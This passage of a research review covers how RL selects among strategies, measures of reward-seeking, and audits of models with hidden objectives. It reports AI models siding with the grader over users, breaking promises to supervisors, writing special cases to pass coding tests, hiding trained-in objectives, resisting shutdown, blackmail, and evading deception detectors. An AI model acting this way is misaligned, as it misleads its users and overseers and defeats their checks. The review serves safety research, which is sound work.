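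Either way, much depends on what the model does before RL starts. If an agent goes to the coin only once in 10,000 attempts, the logit for that strategy initially rises by at most 0.0001 per unit of time, however good the strategy is. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind and argues for studying the checkpoint where heavy RL begins, since pretraining, midtraining and early SFT have shaped it.

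RL can also spread habits that earn nothing. Let zi be 1 if strategy i shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Under the replicator equation, the share of behaviour that shows the trait changes at the rate

Σ wi(ri − R)zi,

which is the covariance between the trait and the reward. If the CoinRun agent happens to jump constantly whenever it goes right, and only then, jumping starts to spread at a rate of 0.18. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that went with quality became more common, and a trait that went against it became rarer. A trait that no action showed could not change, even if it would have gone with high reward.

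### Two strategies with the same knowledge

To test the mixture model, Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model with two competing strategies. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each of 375 multiple-choice science questions and wrote responses for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Every response starts with the character's name. After SFT on all 1,500 combinations, Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion weights, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

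The researchers then ran RL on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model soon almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. When they ran RL on label B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob, and its accuracy under label A collapsed.

RL mainly changed which character the model used. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. It probably had not gained much either, since the original Gemma model scored 65.1% on the same test.

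If the model used Alice twice as often after RL, accuracy under label A should have roughly doubled, but the measured change doesn't quite match. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their scoring method, which always took the model's most probable next token and so exaggerated small imbalances between the characters. In a preliminary run with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

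The result held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. In another variation, the strategies had no names, and the model reasoned in English under one and in Chinese under the other. After RL on label B, the model always reasoned in Chinese under that label and usually refused under label A, though it occasionally switched to English and answered correctly.

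### More labels and later years

A larger version used six labels and 20 strategies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and three to refuse. RL on labels A, D and F selected the one strategy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. Barzdukas and colleagues were thinking of a scheming model that is unsure which tasks are part of its training. RL could make such a model more certain which tasks those are, and therefore more willing to misbehave on all others.

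Another version concerns developers who keep retraining a model on recent tasks. Each question was labelled with a year from 2024 to 2027, and each of three strategies answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. In the SFT data, 80% of responses used a 2024 cutoff, 15% a 2025 cutoff and 5% a 2026 cutoff. After RL on questions labelled 2025, the model used the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time. After further RL on questions labelled 2026, it used the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. It never answered a question labelled 2027.

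In the first round of RL in this version, the 2025 and 2026 cutoffs tie because both earn full reward on questions from 2025. The 2025 cutoff was three times as common in the SFT data. If that ratio had stayed constant, the 2025 cutoff could have reached at most 75%, so the observed 81% fits the prediction that the more common strategy's lead grows. This evidence is weak because the ratio in the model may have differed from the ratio in the data. The failure to answer questions from 2027 is less informative, because all three strategies refused those questions and selecting among the strategies could not have produced an answer.

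### How far the construction resembles real training

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their experiments as deliberately artificial. They trained the competing strategies into the model themselves and made one half of each strategy a refusal. The model could read the exact kind of task from the labels, and the researchers used the names to identify which strategy it was using. They relaxed several of these features one at a time but found it hard to relax them together.

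The mixture model also assumes that a strategy has the same weight on every prompt. If the researchers had run RL on labels A and B together, Alice and Bob would have earned equal rewards on average, so the equations predict no change. A real network could do better by answering as Alice under label A and as Bob under label B. The experiments show that RL can improve a model on its training tasks while destroying its performance on the same questions under another label, but they don't show that ordinary RL on a leading model works by reweighting a fixed set of strategies.

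### Following the grader

In reinforcement learning on language models, a program or another model, called the grader, scores each response. A model could score well by doing what its users or developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy *reward-seeking*. The two strategies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

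A model can earn a high reward without thinking about its grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards influence its behaviour. They therefore changed those beliefs and measured how much the behaviour changed.

The method fine-tunes one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. A second copy gets the same kinds of documents with the preferences swapped. For instance, the first set might describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer explicit loops. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks.

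Let p be the share of programs with list comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and q the share when users prefer them. The measure is

log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)).

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The researchers use this scale because a share already close to 0% or 100% can't get much closer.

Each set of documents has to put two parties in conflict. In early experiments, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party, and models applied that party's preference to the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents saying that European law favoured list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law and started using list comprehensions. A model that learns only that its grader likes something could similarly infer that users like it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt,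 because a capable model may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the evaluators want.

The measure was tested on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader against users or leadership grew on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the amount varied between them. When the documents set users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply respond more strongly to any document.

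Another test measured the model's honesty. The model made its supervisor a promise that it could keep only by failing to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than before, probably because both drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the two conditions is better evidence than either rate alone. In the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its promises depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded.

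Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86 points.

RL does not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. The o3 results come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, mostly coding, where RL is intense and the grading is often easy to guess. They also can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured one party.

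### Why variety may favour general strategies

Developers usually respond to a narrow solution by training on more varied tasks, but this may also favour reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues describe as a general strategy that scores well across many environments. The post *Physics of RL* explores the question with a toy model and proposes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

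A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each environment has a local strategy that works only there, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, and one general strategy works everywhere. Each strategy earns full reward wherever it works. At the start, each local strategy is ten times as common in its own environment as the general one. Developers can run at most 50 updates across all environments. Each update uses one environment and raises the logit of every strategy that works there by 0.1, as under the replicator equation.

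| Environments | Updates in each | Rise in each local logit | Rise in the general logit | General strategy for each use of the local one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 9.0 |

The local strategy remains more common after training in a single environment, but after training in ten, the general strategy is nine times as common as the local one. The general strategy never earned more reward in any environment. It became more common because all 50 updates reinforced it, while only five reinforced each local strategy.

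In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the start. The threshold is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of variety against starting probability, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. One reader of *Physics of RL* commented that reward-seeking has to transfer between tasks faster than the model can learn each local skill. If local skills are easy to learn, variety may not matter much.

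Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies a similar argument to scheming. A schemer and a reward-seeker, a model whose goal is to score well, each have one goal that applies everywhere, so training could reinforce either in many situations. But a schemer also has to work out each time that scoring well serves its long-term goal. If training never uses the part of that reasoning that would make the schemer stop trying to score well, that part may disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. This is a conjecture, and none of these experiments tested it.

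### Whether more variety favours the intended strategy

Varying the training levels helps when it makes the unwanted strategy fail. If the coin were placed randomly during training, an agent that always goes right would lose some of its reward. Adding thousands of levels with the coin still on the right would penalise an agent that had memorised particular routes, but it would favour both "go right" and "reach the coin".

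Many general strategies are harmless or useful. Arithmetic, an example from another comment on the toy model, works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training environments can favour careful reasoning, honesty or attention to the user's request just as they can favour reward seeking, so variety doesn't determine which general strategy a model learns.

Reward-seeking is harder to remove this way than "go right", because it adapts to whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader will score well in any environment developers add. If the grader mistakenly rewards a convincing fake on 5% of tasks and the intended behaviour on the other 95%, a model that always does what developers intend earns 0.95 on average, while one that follows the grader earns 1. The intended strategy no longer ties for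 the best reward, so in the mixture model it eventually dies out. Adding tasks with the same error rate would not prevent this.

A model that seeks reward can misjudge what the grader will reward and earn less as a result, but further training usually corrects such mistakes. It may then behave differently from a model that earns the same reward by another strategy only when no grader is present, or when the grader can no longer affect the outcomes the reward-seeking model pursues.

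What a model learns also depends on what the reward measures. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used RL to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, aligned behaviour improved even in fields that the training didn't cover. But a model that had learned to recognise which responses alignment graders score highly could also have done well on the study's benchmarks. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the trained models would help show whether they had learned the traits or learned to get high scores from the grader.

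## Telling equivalent models apart and choosing between them

If two models get the same reward or the same held-out score, a developer needs other evidence to choose between them. That evidence can come from their behavior on new inputs, their internal activity or their training data. Some methods work only if the developer already suspects what the difference is.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

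The most direct approach is to find an input on which the candidate solutions give different answers, then decide which answer is right. In CoinRun, a single level with the coin on the left can distinguish an agent that learned to go right from one that learned to reach the coin.

With more candidates, it helps to choose inputs that split them evenly. Suppose there are 16 candidates, one of which is right about everything, and every question has a yes-or-no answer. If half of the remaining candidates answer yes to each question, each label eliminates half of them, and four labels cut the list from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. In general, finding the right one among N candidates takes at least log₂ N labels. A developer who has only inputs on which one candidate disagrees with all the others could need 15 labels.

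Real models make mistakes, so one label may not be enough to choose between even two of them. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If the better model is right on 80% of the questions they disagree on, choosing whichever model is right on one such question, picked at random, selects the better model 80% of the time. Choosing whichever is right on most of five selects it 94% of the time.

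This approach fails if the list omits the right solution or a bad one. For example, with the network that learned to tell stars from moons, a researcher who has thought only of shape and position might put the shapes in new places and label the new pictures. A network that counts white pixels would pass this test, because the moons are still smaller than the stars.

Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no inputs unlike the training data. A model could answer them in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Labels for four of them may eliminate 15 of the 16 listed candidates, but they leave 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of answers to the other 16 inputs, and the remaining candidate gives only one of these. Training would never produce most of the others, but the developer doesn't know which ones it could produce.

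### Training several solutions before choosing

A developer can find candidates by training a model in several ways instead of listing them by hand. Changing the random seed is often not enough, because every copy has the same inductive bias and may rely on the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) therefore trains solutions to differ from one another.

They use one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. The heads also have to give different answers on unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones include cows on sand, one head can learn to go by the animal and another by the background. The loss is

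Σ (error of head i on the labelled data) + λ1 Σ I(i, j) + λ2 Σ Di,

where λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the second and third terms. I(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled inputs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Di grows when the labels that head i gives to the unlabelled inputs occur in unexpected proportions. It stops a head from being different simply by calling every new animal a cow.

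Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could fit the training data and then use the same feature as another head to give the opposite answer on every unlabelled input. If both labels are equally common, the mutual information between two heads' answers is one bit whether they always agree or never agree, because each answer can be predicted from the other. It is zero when the answers are independent, as they are for an animal head and a background head if all four combinations of animal and background are equally common.

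Lee and colleagues choose a head by labeling the few inputs on which the heads differ most and keeping the head with the most correct answers. A person can sometimes choose without new labels by looking at which parts of a training picture affect each head. In one experiment, every picture combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, and either one alone predicted the label. Heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, although the two heads gave the same answer.

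Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures of birds. In training, all the waterbirds appeared on water and all the landbirds on land. The test also included the missing combinations, and the score was the accuracy on the group where the model did worst. With two heads and 16 labels, the method scored 82.4%. Choosing in the same way between two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, so the labels helped little without varied solutions to choose from. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, the method was 90.4% accurate at a new hospital, compared with 67.7% to 86.7% for five other methods that also use unlabelled images.

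Results were worse on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. When researchers used group labels to tune each method, the method's accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best rival. When they tuned without group labels, the method still scored 55.0%, while the best rival fell to 40.6%.

The method depends heavily on the unlabelled inputs. If none of them shows a cow on sand, the animal head and the background head give the same answers, and the loss does not separate them. The developer has to collect inputs in which the feature that matters varies, but does not have to name that feature.

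### Different sensitivities instead of different answers

Teney and colleagues push models apart by comparing their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its output changes when each input value changes slightly. For two models with gradients g1 and g2, they add to the loss

cos²(g1, g2) = (g1 · g2)² ÷ (‖g1‖² ‖g2‖²),

which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

In the first two-feature example, where any weights that add up to 1 fit the data, a model's gradient is its pair of weights. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each uses one feature. But (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) are also perpendicular and fit perfectly, although both mix the features. The problem is more serious with images, where models can have perpendicular gradients just by relying on different single pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, for sensitivity to changes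 that rarely occur in natural images. They use unlabelled images to learn which changes do occur.

The experiment used collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. In each of four tests, only one of the pictures still predicted the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy of the same kind of network when trained on data from the test conditions.

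| Picture that predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight varied models | Training on test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| House number | 50.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Clothing | about 50 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Vehicle | 50.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

Ordinary training produced models that used only the digit, while the eight models between them used all four pictures. Without the second penalty, even 1,024 models averaged 71.9% across the tests, compared with 84.8% for the eight.

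"Best of eight" means the best model on that test, so the table shows which solutions were available, but not whether a developer could have identified them. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network, and the best of 12 models raised accuracy at a new hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. But the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another, and accuracy at familiar hospitals did not help identify either. Labeling 1% of the new hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) was enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

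The two methods have not been compared on equal terms. Lee and colleagues' higher score on Camelyon17 came from training a whole network with unlabelled images, so it doesn't show that their way of separating solutions is better. Teney and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues' method learns only two models, which is too few for the collages. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a small artificial problem, where the heads covered the full range of straight boundaries that fit the data, but they used two heads in their main experiments.

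Both teams worked on classification, where it is easy to tell whether two answers differ. A language model can give the same advice in different words, so a developer would first have to decide which differences count.

### Choosing a checkpoint with cheap tests

Anyone who has saved checkpoints during pretraining has many candidates to choose from. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3 checkpoints using their tests of whether a model follows a shallow pattern or the underlying task. The checkpoint saved after 4.5 trillion tokens did well on most of the tests, and the one saved after 4.9 trillion did badly. Most of the tests need only a prompt and the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so running them takes far less compute than post-training every checkpoint.

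Both checkpoints then received the same post-training. After SFT on mathematics, the 4.5-trillion checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and the other scored 29.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%.

For the second comparison, they fine-tuned both checkpoints on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. They then tried a prefilling attack, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Robustness to this attack was 53% for the 4.5-trillion checkpoint and 21% for the other.

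Wen and colleagues deliberately picked a strong and a weak checkpoint, so the gap between them is larger than what a developer would gain over an ordinary choice. They also post-trained other checkpoints, including the final ones from pretraining and midtraining. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint still did best on both tests, but the later ones did better on tasks similar to the post-training data. A developer who goes back to an earlier checkpoint may therefore lose some performance on those tasks.

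All these checkpoints come from one training run, and results on one of the inexpensive tests were often only weakly related to results on another. The tests predicted two useful properties, but a developer who cares about a third would have to check whether the tests predict it too.

### Auditing for behaviour nobody has listed

An audit starts with a model and no list of objectives it might have. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking and to conceal it. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three worked out what it was.

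People can do this exercise only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that can repeat the investigation. The agent examined versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had each been given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering users or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

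The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. Some models only imitated responses that revealed nothing, while others also trained on their own confessions as examples to avoid. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with a model and sometimes had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

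| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model's answers must continue, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

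The helper model made a large difference. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three tools, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the success of an audit depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that were trained on documents and only imitated responses that revealed nothing. The rate was 22.2% for models trained on conversations and also on confessions to avoid. One model can therefore be much harder to audit than another with the same hidden behaviour.

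Tools that read or change internal activity raised the agent's average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They slightly lowered it on models trained with confessions as examples to avoid. Some tools produced false leads. When a tool increased a model's "honesty", the model often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent time investigating it.

The agent sometimes failed even when a tool gave it useful evidence. In a model that secretly wrote special cases to pass coding tests, one tool found internal patterns related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue, so the tools may be capable of more than these success rates show.

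### Turning internal activity into words

One of the auditing agent's tools used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, which researchers then try to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes the activity in sentences. It uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns a piece of the original model's internal activity into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both are trained together with RL to make the reconstruction accurate.

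This reward does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code with the same score. In practice, the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. On an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

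This kind of tool has become more important to developers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

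Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. If two models give the same answer and write no reasoning, an auditor can tell them apart only by their internal activity or their behaviour on other inputs. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

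### Removing a concept during training

A developer who finds an unwanted concept inside a model can also use it to influence which solution training reaches. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the concept from the model's internal activity while the model trains. If h is the activity at some layer and v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the model continues with

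h − (h · v)v

instead of h. Whatever the model learns in this state, it has to learn without using v.

Ablation prevents training from strengthening the unwanted concept but doesn't undo what the model learned earlier. In the two-feature example, suppose the second feature is the unwanted concept. Ablation sets x2 to zero during training, so the output on every example is w1y and a perfect fit requires w1 = 1. The loss no longer depends on w2, so this weight keeps its starting value. If w2 starts at 0, training ends at (1, 0) and the model ignores the second feature. If earlier training left w2 at 0.5, the second feature affects the output again once the developer stops the ablation.

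The study of persona patterns in emergent misalignment used a procedure of this kind to prevent broad misalignment. This method needs no change to the training data and no examples from the new setting. But researchers have to identify the direction, and if the model also represents the concept in another direction, it can learn to use that one instead. Ablation can also do harm when the task needs the concept. For example, a model would struggle to learn to recognise malicious code without access to the concept of malice.

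*Anatomy of Post-Training* describes a gentler alternative for RL and for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It keeps the concept but subtracts its contribution from the reward:

new reward = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. With a suitable λ, flattery, for instance, no longer earns anything by itself. A negative λ rewards the concept more than the data does, so a developer can also use the method to strengthen a trait.

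To test this and other methods, the researchers rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in Llama-3.1-8B's training data to show a trait such as overconfidence or excessive cheerfulness. Correcting the reward, inoculation prompting, and adding the trait to the model's internal activity during training each reduced the trait substantially. Deleting the words that expressed the trait was less reliable for broad traits, probably because they don't depend on particular words.

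### Predicting side effects from the data

It would take fewer resources to find out what a model would learn from a dataset before training on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses a sparse autoencoder for this as well, comparing the features active in preferred and rejected responses and running statistical tests to find those that differ. A person can then look through the list for concepts the model should not learn. The paper applies the method to Dolci, a public dataset, and finds that training on it made a model more sycophantic and easier to talk into breaking its rules.

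Some datasets have effects that their content does not suggest. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for such datasets automatically. They wanted each one to cause a chosen behaviour, look like ordinary post-training data, and give readers no reason to expect the behaviour. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. The datasets covered eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening users and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions with ordinary answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

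The team then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each one caused. They excluded four people who missed an obvious case. Many datasets turned out to cause several of the behaviours, so the team scored the answers in two ways.

| | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
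| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The scores in the first column are inflated because 67% of the datasets in the study made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Somebody who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers without reading any of the datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second column is strict, because it counts any answer other than the intended behaviour as wrong, even if the dataset did cause the behaviour named. On both measures, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers, who did only somewhat better than chance.

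Ye and colleagues also set an easier task than a developer would face, because everyone knew the eight possible behaviours. In another test, a language model had to guess side effects without a list, with four guesses per dataset. For 19% of the datasets, none of the guesses matched the intended behaviour at all.

The effect of a dataset also depends on the model trained on it. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that affected one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained five other models from two families on every dataset. In 72% of cases, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five. This figure was 84% for datasets whose effect language models had predicted correctly and 53% for datasets whose effect they had all missed. The surprising effects therefore depended more on the particular model, as subliminal learning does.

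Many of the effects were weak, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained the same model again. The search also selected datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so the scores do not measure how well people or models would predict the effects of ordinary data. But surprising effects also occur outside such experiments. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest and that Anthropic identified only after releasing the model.

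### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which candidates disagree | A list of candidates | Finding the inputs and labelling a few | A solution that nobody listed passes |
| Training varied solutions, then choosing | Unlabelled inputs from the new setting | Extra training and some labels | The inputs lack the combinations that separate the solutions |
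| Cheap tests of checkpoints | Tests that predict behaviour after post-training | Little, if the checkpoints exist | The tests don't predict the property that matters |
| Auditing | Some idea of what would be suspicious | Many conversations with each model | Auditors miss the behaviour or follow false leads |
| Concept ablation | The unwanted concept and where the model represents it | Finding the concept and changing the training procedure | The model represents the concept elsewhere, or the task requires it |
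| Prediction from data | The dataset | A reader's time or a few calls to a language model | The effect depends on the model or the training settings |

Several of the methods work better together. Labelled inputs are good evidence but require a list of candidates, and audits and predictions from data can add uncertain suspicions to that list. For example, when the auditing agent suspected that a model favoured people from Anthropic, it asked for feedback while posing as staff from different companies. This is a disagreement test, because a model that is fair to everyone and one that favours Anthropic give different answers.

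Cost also affects which method a developer can use at each stage. Reading a dataset is cheap enough to do before every training run, even if it catches only some problems. Training several complete versions of a leading language model would be extremely expensive. Varying only the last layer or choosing among existing checkpoints is more realistic, but offers a narrower choice of models.

### When a test stops being evidence

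Once a developer has used a test to choose a model, the winning score is no longer a fair estimate of how well that model does. Suppose 16 models each have a true accuracy of 50%. On a test of 100 questions, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best score will be about 59% on average. The model with that score is no better than the others, and it will score about 50% on 100 fresh questions.

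A larger search makes the problem worse. Ye and colleagues' search tried thousands of datasets and scored them with one language model, so it could find datasets that scored well without having the intended properties. They therefore rescored the results with a different model, not used in the search, and 28% of the 9,119 candidates failed this second check. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their models to develop auditing tools and included those models in their overall results. In one of their success stories, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, but the audited model was one of those 12, so this is weaker evidence than the same result on a model not used to develop the tools.

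New questions of the same kind can correct for this sort of luck. Teney and colleagues' result with 1% of the hospital images suggests that a small labelled sample can be enough to choose the model, so researchers can report its accuracy on the rest.

Training on a test causes a deeper problem because it changes the model. Sheshadri and colleagues' models often confessed to their hidden behaviour until the researchers trained them not to. Afterwards they confessed much less often but still had the behaviour. Someone who knew only the confession rate would have concluded that the behaviour was nearly gone. New questions of the same kind would not have helped, because the models had learned how to respond to such questions in general. Similarly, Anthropic's honeypot training almost eliminated blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not prevent misconduct in less familiar situations.

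The same applies to tools that read a model's internal activity. Suppose a developer lowers the reward whenever a detector finds signs of deception inside the model. The model can avoid the penalty by not deceiving anyone, or by representing deception in a way that the detector misses. Both earn the same reward, and the detector can no longer tell them apart. To find out which the model has learned, the developer needs a test that was not used in training and that uses a different method from the detector.
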